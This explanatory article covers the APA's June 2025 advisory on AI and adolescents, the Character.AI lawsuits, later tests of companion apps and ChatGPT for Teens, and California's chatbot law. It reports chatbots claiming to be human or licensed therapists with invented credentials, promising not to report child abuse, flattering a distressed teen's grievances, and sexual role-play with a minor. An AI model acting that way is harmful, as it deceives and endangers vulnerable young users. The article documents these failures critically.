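# The American Psychological Association's June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescent well-being

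## The Character.AI lawsuits and the APA's first warnings, 2024 to May 2025

The American Psychological Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*, released on 3 June 2025, is a health advisory about how AI affects young people, by which it means those aged about 10 to 25. It asks parents, educators, policymakers and technology companies to protect them from manipulative design, harmful content and simulated relationships that displace real ones. Two lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI had already made the dangers of such relationships national news, and the association had twice raised its concerns with a federal regulator.

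The American Psychological Association (APA) is the largest body of psychologists in the United States. It is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, which has the same initials but represents medical doctors. An APA health advisory is a public statement that summarizes the evidence on a question and recommends what to do. It has no legal force. An expert panel wrote the AI advisory, and its members included the bullying researcher Dorothy Espelage, according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025). The advisory was modeled on the APA's 2023 advisory on adolescent social media use. Kaminske, in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, describes the two as similar and notes that neither calls the technology all good or all bad.

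### How Character.AI works

Character.AI is an app and website where people converse with invented personalities called "characters". Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had worked on conversational AI at Google, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in November 2021. A character may imitate a celebrity, a fictional figure or a member of some profession. Users can pick an existing character or make their own, and the Texas lawsuit's *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) describes how they make one. The maker enters a name, a tagline, a short description and a greeting, and can add a longer "definition", usually sample dialogue. The maker also chooses whether the character is public, private or open only to people with a link. A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts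 of text how to continue a conversation, generates every line after the greeting, and the maker never sees what the character says to other people.

US law largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The Texas families argued that their claims concern the company's own conduct, not other people's posts, because its model produces the characters' words.

The same arrangement let "therapists" and "psychologists" fill the site with no therapist involved. Anyone could type the title into the name box, and the model would write in a therapist's manner and often make up credentials. In November 2024 the families' lawyers questioned a character named "Psychotherapist". Its replies claimed a master's degree from a school in Copenhagen and 14 years of practice, and offered therapy to a user in Texas. When the tester posed as a man who was sexually abusing his 15-year-old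 niece, the replies promised not to report him based on what he had described. Texas law requires mental health professionals to report suspected child abuse.

Those lawyers had a stake in the outcome, but a reporter got much the same result. In *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, Harrison Dupré describes asking a popular "therapist" character whether it was a real person. It replied that it was human, was licensed and had a Harvard degree, which contradicted the disclaimer at the foot of the chat. The character's profile showed more than a million conversations. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and allied groups complained to state and federal authorities that therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio gave out fabricated license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

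### The Florida case

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) opens by alleging that AI developers deliberately give their systems human qualities "to obfuscate between fiction and reality". The account that follows consists of her allegations, not findings, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarizes them.

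Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. One of the characters he talked to presented itself as a licensed therapist, but he spent most of his time with characters from the *Game of Thrones* franchise, and some of those conversations became romantic and sexual. Within a couple of months he had grown withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen and felt he had fallen in love with her. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In late February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character about coming home to her. The reply urged him to do so, and he died by suicide within about an hour.

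Garcia mainly argued that the app is a defective product and that its makers are liable for the harm its design caused. She also alleged negligence, failure to warn parents, and deceptive trade practices, because the company offered characters that insisted they were real people, including mental health professionals.

### The Texas case

On 9 December 2024 two Texas families sued the same defendants. One of the children, identified in the complaint as J.F., was a 17-year-old with high-functioning autism who had begun using the app at 15 without his parents' knowledge. By his parents' account, he then stopped talking almost entirely, lost twenty pounds in a few months and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. When his mother took his phone in October 2023, he punched, kicked and bit her. She found the app on it the following week.

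The case rests mainly on the screenshots she saved. In one, a character brings up self-harm. In another, J.F. plans to show his parents his injuries, and a character replies that they do not "sound like the type of people to care". In a third, a character describes killing parents as an understandable response to limits on screen time. A "psychologist" character suggested that his parents had robbed him of his childhood. The other child, B.R., started using the app at nine and used it for almost two years. Her mother alleges that it repeatedly exposed her to sexual content during that time.

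Besides product liability, the families alleged that the company collected data from children under 13 without parental consent, that its characters practiced psychotherapy without a license, and that Google knowingly helped bring a dangerous product to market. They wanted a court to take the app offline until the defendants could show they had fixed it. Google responded that it is a separate company from Character.AI (Michigan Public, 2024). However, it had paid a reported sum of nearly $3 billion to license the startup's technology and rehire its founders.

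If the screenshots are authentic, they show that the system could produce such replies to a distressed teenager and that nothing in the product reliably stopped it. It is uncertain how far they support the claim that the app caused J.F.'s decline. The complaint bases that claim largely on the fact that he deteriorated after he started using the app. But he had already struggled at school, and his parents could capture only a fraction of his conversations; the company held the rest. The complaint also records a character asking him to promise not to hurt himself again and to call a hotline.

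### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiff's facts as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. They argued that the characters' output is speech and that users have a right to receive it, just as they have a right to video games and social media. They also argued that the app is a service, not a product, and that they owed Sewell no legal duty of care.

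Judge Anne Conway rejected most of this in an order filed on 21 May 2025. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output is speech. She said the defendants had pointed to media that courts protect without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" belong with them. Conway drew on a concurring opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI model. The ruling left open whether chatbot output is protected.

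On product liability the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida drew a line between the app's design and the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could not use product law to attack the ideas. She could use it to attack design choices, and the order lists several from her complaint:

- the app did not confirm users' ages
- it had no mechanism for reporting problems
- users could not exclude indecent content
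- the characters had human mannerisms, such as stuttering and "typing" dots

The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. It also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which was enough to establish a duty of care. Google remained in the case because it had allegedly supplied components and knowingly helped Character.AI. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was aimed at Sewell and not at his mother.

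The court let the deceptive practices claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. She had not specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed. The Florida case involved fake therapists, which concerned the APA, but it centered on a fictional lover.

FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, objected to the decision. Its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory", and the group backed the company's request for an immediate appeal. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the ruling would bring more such suits and warned that early wins might offer plaintiffs "false hope". That caution was fair, because surviving a motion to dismiss only gives a plaintiff the chance to prove her facts, and Garcia never had to prove hers.

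### Settlement and bankruptcy

A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. Duffy reported for CNN that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Law360 also lists the settlement news under the two Texas families' case. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreements as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit for good cause. As a result, no jury considered whether a chatbot caused Sewell's death or J.F.'s violence.

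On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reports that the bankruptcy court approved bidding rules for a sale on 4 November.

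### The APA goes to the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2024, the month of the Texas filing and long before any of this was settled, the APA wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. Harrison Dupré, relying on the news site Mashable, reports that both lawsuits prompted the letter. Mashable's story, preserved in Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025), emphasizes the Texas one. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, asked the agency to investigate chatbots that pass themselves off as human and as licensed professionals. Stopping that, he wrote, "seems to fit squarely within the mission of the FTC". An investigation could have forced companies to hand over internal data and led to enforcement.

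Evans presented his case to an FTC panel in person in February 2025, again citing the two teenagers, according to a *New York Times* report carried by the Salt Lake Tribune (2025). He objected to how the chatbots responded to users, as well as to their false credentials. Clinicians are supposed to question a patient's dangerous beliefs, but Evans said the chatbots had encouraged such beliefs, using "algorithms that are antithetical to what a trained clinician would do". A human therapist who gave the same answers could lose a license or face criminal charges.

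This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy, and the Texas complaint traces it to training that relies too heavily on people's preferences. People tend to like agreement, so adjusting a model toward the replies they like makes it more likely to agree. When J.F. complained about his parents, the "psychologist" character amplified his grievance, which is what Evans feared. A false license makes the problem worse by giving the agreement a professional's authority, but removing the license would not solve it.

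Character.AI replied that every chat reminded users that characters are not real people, that "therapist" and "doctor" characters had an extra warning against relying on them for professional advice, and that it displayed a helpline when suicide was mentioned. It also said that more than 80% of its users were adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the families, thought the disclaimers were too weak to break the illusion when the conversation itself contradicted them. Transcripts of characters insisting that they are human support her view.

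The psychologist and AI entrepreneur S. Gabe Hatch posed a stronger challenge to Evans. He had 830 people compare replies from ChatGPT and human clinicians to written scenes of couples in therapy, and they rated ChatGPT's higher overall. With therapists in short supply, that is a reason not to dismiss the technology, and the APA did not. Vaile Wright, its senior director of healthcare innovation, said it had no blanket objection to chatbots. But the people in Hatch's experiment judged how helpful a reply seemed, and such ratings cannot show whether a reply was good care or the kind Evans objected to, which pleases people but harms them.

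The lawsuits demonstrably shaped the letter and the presentation, but their connection to the advisory is harder to establish. The advisory appeared two weeks after Conway's ruling, though the timing alone doesn't show a link, and the APA had other reasons to write it. EducationHQ notes that it follows two earlier APA reports, on social media and on video content, and quotes the advisory's plea that "we do not repeat the same harmful mistakes made with social media". The advisory also covers far more than the APA had raised with the FTC, which was the problem of chatbots posing as therapists.

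## What the June 2025 advisory recommends and why

Mitch Prinstein, then the APA's chief of psychology and a professor at the University of North Carolina, led the panel that wrote the advisory. Several of its members, including Espelage, had worked on the association's social media advice two years earlier. The Wellesley Centers for Women's *Talking to AI* names another, Linda Charmaraman, who directs a research lab on young people and media.

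The panel addressed adolescents as well as the adults and companies it thought should protect them. It expected families and schools to act on some of the advice immediately, and thought the rest would need action from platforms or lawmakers. The advisory covers more than chatbots. The American Psychological Association distinguishes "generative AI", which produces text, images, audio and video, from "interactive AI", which converses with people, tailors lessons to them or recommends content. Companion chatbots are both generative and interactive. The panel also considered automated decisions, such as school admissions and grading, that can affect a young person for years.

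Prinstein described AI as "neither inherently good nor bad", so the recommendations include encouragement as well as restrictions. The panel also regarded age as "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence" (quoted by the UNC School of Education). Advice that suits a 12-year-old may not suit a 16-year-old, and two 16-year-olds can differ widely in temperament and judgment. Timing also mattered to the panel, because teenagers had joined social media platforms built for adults in large numbers years before basic protections arrived. Prinstein said schools were still "playing catch-up" on social media and that there was time to avoid a repeat with AI (Chatterjee, 2025, *A new health advisory calls on AI developers to protect young people*).

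### Boundaries with simulated relationships

The panel's first recommendation concerns chatbots that companies design to simulate human relationships and market as companions or experts. One reason is that adolescents are less likely than adults to question whether a bot's information is accurate or what the bot is for. They may also struggle to tell "simulated empathy" from real understanding, according to a passage quoted in Gallagher's *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (2025). The panel infers that adolescents will trust AI characters more and be easier to influence, particularly when a character acts as a friend or mentor.

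A teenager can know that a chatbot is software and still take its advice as they would a friend's. According to a question-and-answer article from Stanford University (2025), young people know that AI companions are fantasy, yet the programs still "really feel like friends".

The rest of the argument is that a relationship with a chatbot may displace relationships with people or interfere with them. Prinstein (2025) explained how in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. Teenagers learn empathy and compromise by working through disagreements and misunderstandings with friends, and a chatbot that agrees with everything gives them no such practice. Prinstein described a cycle in which a teenager who finds people difficult retreats to a bot, falls further behind socially, meets more rejection and retreats again.

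Prinstein made both claims more strongly in his testimony. He counted every hour with a chatbot as an hour of lost practice with people, which is true only if the teenager would otherwise have spent it with people. An hour that would have gone to television involves no such loss, and a chat about how to make up with a friend might even help. The advisory's claim, that chatbots *may* displace relationships, is easier to defend. Prinstein also told the senators that young people are more likely to trust information from AI than from their parents and teachers. The advisory only compares adolescents with adults. Judging by their titles, the two works he cited for the stronger claim are about social media use and early childhood education.

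The panel asks developers to prioritize features that prevent exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real relationships. Its examples are regular reminders that the user is talking to a bot and suggestions to seek out other people. It asks policymakers to require that AI systems designed for adolescents protect their mental and emotional health. It asks parents and teachers to explain that AI output can be wrong, what some bots are built to get from their users, and how to recognize misinformation.

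### AI for adolescents that differs from AI for adults

The second recommendation is that products for adolescents should have stricter safeguards than products for adults, because adolescents' brains are still developing. Prinstein told the Senate that the brain regions behind the craving for attention and approval mature rapidly at puberty, while those used to control impulses and weigh risks are not fully mature until the mid-20s. The panel defines adolescence as lasting until about 25 for the same reason.

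Jacqueline Nesi, a panel member and psychologist at Brown University, adds a practical reason in *What should we do about kids and AI?* She writes that it is better to build something safe for teenagers from the start than to retrofit a product made for adults. She was giving her own views, not the APA's.

The recommendation has five parts. Much of the practical detail below comes from what Prinstein told senators in September 2025, when he was arguing for legislation.

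Age-appropriate defaults are protective settings for privacy, content and interaction limits that apply unless someone changes them. Prinstein objected to optional protections because companies can bury them in a settings menu. Defaults protect teenagers even when their parents have never heard of the app, as J.F.'s parents had not.

Transparency and explainability mean that users can tell what they are dealing with and get a clear explanation of how it works. Prinstein wanted companies to disclose "clearly, conspicuously, and persistently" that the user is talking to a machine. He also wanted them to reveal enough about their training data for outsiders to check it for bias and errors.

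Reducing persuasive design means removing features that keep people using a product or steer what they do. With chatbots, the main target is sycophancy. In his written answers to senators, *"Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" Questions for the Record*, Prinstein (2025) called constant agreement "the core mechanic of the product", which no parent can switch off. Reducing persuasive design is probably the most demanding of the five parts, because companies would have to make their products less appealing to some of their keenest users.

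Human oversight and support make a person available when the software can't handle a situation. Prinstein's example was a child who tells a chatbot about abuse. He wanted a qualified person to review such cases and respond, and users in acute crisis to get direct links to services staffed by people.

The last part is rigorous testing. Prinstein asked Congress to require independent pre-release tests for harm to users' psychological and social development. These tests would be much broader than checking whether a model refuses to discuss weapons or sex, and harder to carry out, because harm to a user's friendships may take years to appear.

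### A chatbot that goes to dinner

Prinstein gave the Senate an example of the deception he had in mind, in which a chatbot writes, "hold on, my parents are calling me to dinner", and tells the user to come back in half an hour. He did not name a product or produce a transcript, but the example is realistic. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested Character.AI with accounts modeled on teenagers, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a companion telling a supposed 14-year-old that it often dreams about holding them.

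Suppose a real 14-year-old receives the dinner message. The message implies that the program has a home and a family, and it sets a time for the teenager to return.

The first recommendation would add a periodic reminder that the companion is a bot. That would do little on its own, as Character.AI's disclaimers had shown. The transparency in the second recommendation would have to apply to the message itself, so that the program did not claim to have parents. Less persuasive design would remove the appointment and might replace it with the kind of prompt Prinstein suggested to senators, to "take a break and connect with someone offline". The teenager would then read that the program is software with no dinner to go to, and that this might be a good time to go and find the family.

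If the conversation had already lasted for hours, a default limit on interaction could end it without anyone having to find a setting. Testers posing as 14-year-olds could have caught the message before release. Human oversight would affect this exchange only if the teenager replied with something alarming, such as being afraid to go downstairs. Lessons in AI literacy, the panel's ninth recommendation, might help the teenager recognize the message as a trick even if the company changed nothing.

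The example is less clear-cut in role-play. A user who asks for a story about a schoolgirl expects her to have parents and isn't deceived when she mentions them. Yet Sewell Setzer became attached to a character he knew from television. Kaminske and Nesi both go through the recommendations one by one, and neither reports a rule for such cases, so a developer would have to decide how often to interrupt the story.

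### Learning, harmful content and health information

The third recommendation encourages uses of AI that help adolescents develop. The panel says AI helps students brainstorm, organize and summarize material, which can make key concepts easier to understand and retain. It asks students to question what the AI produces and to use it alongside their existing ways of learning. Kaminske, who writes about the science of learning, supports the advice but sees a risk in letting AI summarize notes, because deciding what to write down is part of learning and the student loses that step.

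The fourth recommendation is that developers protect adolescents from age-inappropriate, dangerous, illegal or discriminatory content, and from content that vulnerable users might imitate. Developers should also let users report problems and adjust the restrictions, and should work with psychologists and educators. The panel reasons that exposure to harmful content is associated with anxiety and depression. Nesi adds that repeated exposure can desensitize young people and make false claims more believable. Prinstein testified that the panel was also concerned about bias, because AI systems had largely been designed by unrepresentative groups of adults and often tested on unrepresentative samples.

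The fifth recommendation covers health information. Adolescents often look for it online, perhaps especially on subjects they would be embarrassed to raise with an adult, and a wrong answer can lead to misdiagnosis or harmful behavior. In Kaminske's summary, the panel wants systems that provide such information to ensure it is accurate "and/or" warn explicitly and repeatedly that it may not be. The systems should also state that they do not replace professional advice and direct users to someone such as a pediatrician or school counselor. The panel wants parents and teachers to repeat the warning. The "and/or" is a weakness because it would let a company meet that part of the recommendation with warnings alone.

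### Privacy and likeness

The sixth recommendation asks companies to be open about the data they collect from adolescents and to give users control over it. It also asks them to limit using the data for advertising, selling it to third parties, or using it beyond its original purpose. The panel extends this to biometric and neural data from newer devices, which can reveal a person's mental state. Prinstein told the Senate that most adolescents cannot meaningfully consent to data collection on this scale. He read the recommendation as requiring privacy by default, with data shared only after an informed choice to opt in.

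The seventh recommendation concerns young people's likeness, meaning their image and voice. Other people can use AI to turn these into fake and often sexual material for bullying, and Prinstein testified that one photograph from a social media profile is enough. The panel wants platforms to restrict such uses. It asks parents and teachers to discuss the dangers of posting pictures and what to do when a fake appears. Schools should consider policies on hateful AI-generated content, since classmates are likely to do much of the harm.

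### Parents, schools and researchers

Parents often lack the time to learn about each new technology, so the eighth recommendation asks companies, policymakers, educators and health professionals to work together to produce clear guidance for them. Platforms should also offer parental controls that are easy to use and adjust, with interactive tutorials. Prinstein later warned against expecting much from such controls, writing that most parents have never used the products their children use and that the basic problem is how companies design those products.

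The ninth recommendation is for AI literacy education. The panel wants schools to teach it within core subjects, including computer science, social studies and ethics, and to train teachers to do so. Students would practice with real tools, evaluate the tools' output, and discuss bias and privacy. The panel also wants policymakers to write national and state guidelines, and developers to explain their algorithms and data collection in terms people can follow. Finally, it asks adults to set an example, on the grounds that their use of AI strongly influences how adolescents use it.

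Finally, the panel asks for more funding for longitudinal studies, research designs that can separate cause from coincidence, more diverse participants and access to company data. Nesi calls the request a "shameless" plug from the researchers. In his written answers, Prinstein proposed an experiment that would compare how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot, and then measure how well they solve problems and manage their emotions.

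This last request implies that nobody has yet run such studies. If so, the harm described under the first recommendation is largely a prediction from older research on friendship and development. Prinstein argued that this older research is enough to act on, and that waiting for long-term results would leave children as subjects in an uncontrolled experiment. That is a reasonable case for minor precautions such as reminders, but a weaker one for measures that would take away something teenagers value.

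### What the advisory leaves out

No company has to follow the advisory, and even a willing one would find it hard to tell when it had complied. The recommendations, as Kaminske and Nesi report them, contain no numbers. They call for "regular" reminders with no stated frequency, interaction limits with no number of minutes, and rigorous testing with no standard for passing. This was a defensible choice for a panel that wanted to speak early about a rapidly changing technology, since any figure might have been arbitrary and soon out of date. But it also lets a company claim to follow the advice after doing very little.

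Neither account includes a minimum age or a ban on any type of product. This fits the panel's premise that age is a poor guide to maturity, and Kaminske also concludes that hard rules for everyone are difficult to justify. But the premise makes the second recommendation harder to apply, because a company cannot give adolescents different settings unless it knows which users are adolescents, and neither account mentions a demand for age checks. The panel's upper limit of 25 adds to the difficulty, because it would put millions of legal adults in the protected group.

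### Common Sense Media's case for keeping minors out

Five weeks before the advisory appeared, Common Sense Media took a stricter position. In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), it said that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions and that companies should verify ages by a better method than asking users. It wanted the law to enforce this, as the title of The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025) indicates.

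The group based this on tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products, which it ran with a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school. On Character.AI, companions told every test account more than once that they were real, though they also often admitted they were not human. The platform had added protections for teenagers after the lawsuits, but for some testers these seemed to disappear when they switched from text to voice. In one voice conversation, a companion engaged in sexual role-play with a user who had said they were 14.

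Common Sense Media found that AI companions could offer teenagers a place to talk without judgment, encourage creative writing, give sensible advice about friendship, and provide information that other people kept from them, for example about sexuality. But the group concluded that "you can't separate the good from the bad", because the same companion that helps with a quarrel will go on to almost any other subject. Whether it helps depends on how vulnerable the user is and how well they keep the relationship in perspective, and the company profits from attachment either way. On this view, reminders and better defaults don't fix the underlying problem, which is the product's purpose.

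The APA's approach also has advantages over a ban. It covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, which a lonely teenager can also treat as a friend, and its protections don't end at 18. It preserves the benefits that Common Sense Media acknowledged. It also depends less on age gates, which Common Sense Media's testers got past easily. If teenagers can evade a ban by entering a false birthday, they may end up using the adult version, with fewer protections than before. For this reason, the group called for real age checks along with its ban.

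Because the testers were looking for problems, the tests show what these products could do, but not how often they did it to ordinary users. Still, for the companion apps on sale in spring 2025, the case for keeping minors out was the stronger one. The safeguards that the APA wanted either did not exist or did not work, and the advisory gave parents no clear guidance for the meantime. Nina Vasan, who founded the Stanford lab, said, "Until there are stronger safeguards, kids should not be using them." By September Prinstein had moved closer to that position. He told the Senate that the advisory's central message was that AI systems designed for adults are "fundamentally inappropriate for youth", though he asked Congress for testing and safer defaults rather than a ban.

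## How lawmakers and companies responded, June 2025 to December 2026

Many of the advisory's proposals were already circulating when it appeared, so a law that requires chatbots to issue reminders does not prove that its sponsors had read it. Citations of the advisory and records of companies consulting the APA are better evidence. The clearest citations come from the APA's own testimony to Congress, and the clearest consultation involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The laws that most resemble the advisory have other, better documented origins.

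### Prinstein's requests to Congress

Prinstein testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. His written statement cited the advisory three times, on AI systems designed for adults, on bias and on privacy. He then asked Congress to write much of the advice into law.

| The advisory's advice | What Prinstein asked Congress to do |
|---|---|
| Remind users that they are talking to a bot | Require clear and persistent disclosure |
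| Make a person available when software can't cope | Require a qualified human in high-stakes uses, including mental health care |
| Test products rigorously | Require independent tests for psychological and social harm before release |
| Set protective defaults and reduce persuasive design | Require the most protective privacy settings by default and limit manipulative features |
| Limit the use of adolescents' data | Ban the sale or unapproved commercial use of minors' data, and protect biometric and neural data |
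| Protect young people's likeness | Let victims sue over deepfakes made without their consent |
| Teach AI literacy | Pay for school programs designed with psychologists' help |
| Fund long-term research | Commit sustained federal money to independent scientists and get them access to company data |

Some of these requests go beyond the advisory. The panel had asked policymakers to regulate AI systems designed for adolescents, whereas Prinstein wanted pre-release testing for any system that young people might use, which would include ChatGPT. He also asked Congress to make it illegal for a chatbot to pose as a licensed professional, the problem Evans had taken to the FTC. Several pages of the testimony concern AI toys for children up to age six, whom the advisory does not cover. The requests are narrower in one respect, because the ban on selling data would protect minors but not the young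 adults whom the advisory also counts as adolescents.

Like the advisory, the requests give little detail. Prinstein did not say how often a chatbot should identify itself or what would count as passing a test. He also did not say who would enforce the new duties, except for those on deepfakes.

His description of adult AI systems as "fundamentally inappropriate for youth" was firmer in tone than his remark in June that AI is neither good nor bad in itself. That may be partly because he was making a case for legislation.

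The three citations show that the advisory reached the subcommittee, but they are weak evidence that it influenced anyone there, because the APA was citing its own work.

The association returned to the subject of therapy in November 2025 with a second AI advisory, *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, which covers chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health. It is not limited to adolescents. The advisory attributes demand for these tools partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers and gaps in insurance. The Jed Foundation welcomed it in *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* as "one of the clearest statements yet" on how AI tools are affecting mental health.

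### OpenAI consults the APA

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a set of written rules for how its models should behave. On 18 December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) reports that the APA reviewed an early draft, and lists four commitments:

- put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
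- treat teenagers as teenagers, neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults
- be transparent by setting clear expectations

All four of OpenAI's commitments have counterparts in the advisory. The commitment to offline relationships addresses the panel's fear that chatbots would displace friends, and the commitment to treat teenagers as teenagers reflects the advisory's call for products that differ from those for adults. OpenAI also promised to apply the under-18 rules whenever it was unsure of a user's age, which puts age-appropriate defaults into practice. However, the announcement includes no limits on data use comparable to the advisory's and no promise of independent testing before release.

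It is hard to tell how much of this came from the APA. OpenAI credits the association with "important insights for the long term" but does not name any change it made as a result. The statement Evans supplied gives general advice to AI developers but does not endorse the principles. He also wrote that young people's use of AI should be "thoroughly supervised", a higher standard than any of the four commitments sets.

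The APA may have improved the principles, but OpenAI was already under pressure to produce something like them. It had announced a system for identifying teenage users in September 2025, after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had enabled his suicide. Vaishnavi J, Meta's former head of youth policy, wrote in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that bad headlines and lawsuits had forced OpenAI to deal with teen safety.

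The APA and OpenAI worked more closely in 2026. They held a joint meeting on gaps in support for young people and announced further work on 6 August. According to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), they plan guides for parents and resources to help clinicians and school psychologists recognize overreliance on AI. They will also bring together teenagers, families and professionals to discuss how young people use AI. Evans described the purpose as making sure that psychologists' knowledge "reaches the people building these systems".

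That is a reasonable argument for working with a company whose products teenagers already use. But the APA did not say in its announcement whether OpenAI is paying it, or how it would stay free to criticize the company. Other organizations have been more open. The Child Mind Institute, for example, disclosed that the OpenAI Foundation was supporting its research on chatbots and young people's mental health. The APA's omission leaves parents unable to judge how independent the planned guides will be, though it does not show that OpenAI paid the association. The APA had told Congress that research on AI and children should come from scientists without conflicts of interest.

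OpenAI's September 2026 offer of $5 million for research on how AI affects teenagers raises a similar question. Applicants must disclose financial relationships, and reviewers are to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they reflect badly on AI companies. The SmarterArticles blog post *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) called this either admirable self-awareness or a neat summary of the problem, and "probably both". The advisory also called for more research, but with these grants a company under study chooses which projects to fund.

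### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, twelve days after announcing its work with the APA. It is a mode of ChatGPT, not a separate app, and it switches on automatically if users give their age as 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders, tutoring tools, repeated cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's. The updated rules say that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or a body, so it could not tell a teenager that it had been called to dinner.

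Child-safety experts liked some of these promises but wanted proof. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out that OpenAI had not published error rates for its age prediction. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objected that there was "no accountability mechanism". OpenAI said full-time employees review flagged messages before any alert goes out and that it aims to notify parents within an hour. Golin doubted it had hired enough reviewers and asked for figures on staffing and daily reviews.

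Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supported the alerts. She said that one of the most effective treatments for adolescent eating disorders relies on parents, and that fewer than one in five people with an eating disorder report ever being treated for it. But all three experts saw a weakness in limiting alerts to linked accounts. Golin argued that most parents never use such tools and that protective defaults work far better. Prinstein had asked Congress to require such defaults.

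Tests soon supported the skeptics. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute published under Common Sense Media's name, rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It draws on more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after.

The testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. None of the parents received an alert, but an account that had spent weeks on such topics triggered two, both within an hour. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to suggest help in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided in advance that it should. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13. Some protections worked, including the refusal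 to engage in explicit sexual role-play.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to its help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but not all. The institute suspects that alerts depend more on a user's history than on the severity of a message. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few accounts. The institute also acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the teen mode may not be responsible for every difference, though that does not excuse the failures after the launch.

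The adult accounts that never switched illustrate the age-check problem that the advisory left open. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky nevertheless call a distinct experience for minors the right direction. Evans had continued to appear alongside the company. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) covers a 5 October panel where he spoke and which OpenAI's chief global affairs officer moderated.

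### California's companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243 imposes duties that match the advisory's recommendations on simulated relationships and harmful content. Companies must tell minors that they are talking to an AI, periodically remind them of this and suggest breaks, keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

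State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion chatbot bill in January 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2025) records that the state Senate passed it on 3 June, the day the advisory appeared. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that the bill already included reminders, suicide protocols and a restriction on unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, so these provisions could not have come from the advisory.

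The bill did not move closer to the APA's advice afterward, either. The Assembly narrowed its requirements, exempted some products and removed audits by outside firms, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*. The final version exempts customer service bots, for example, and AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* lists an exemption for video game characters that can discuss only the game. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

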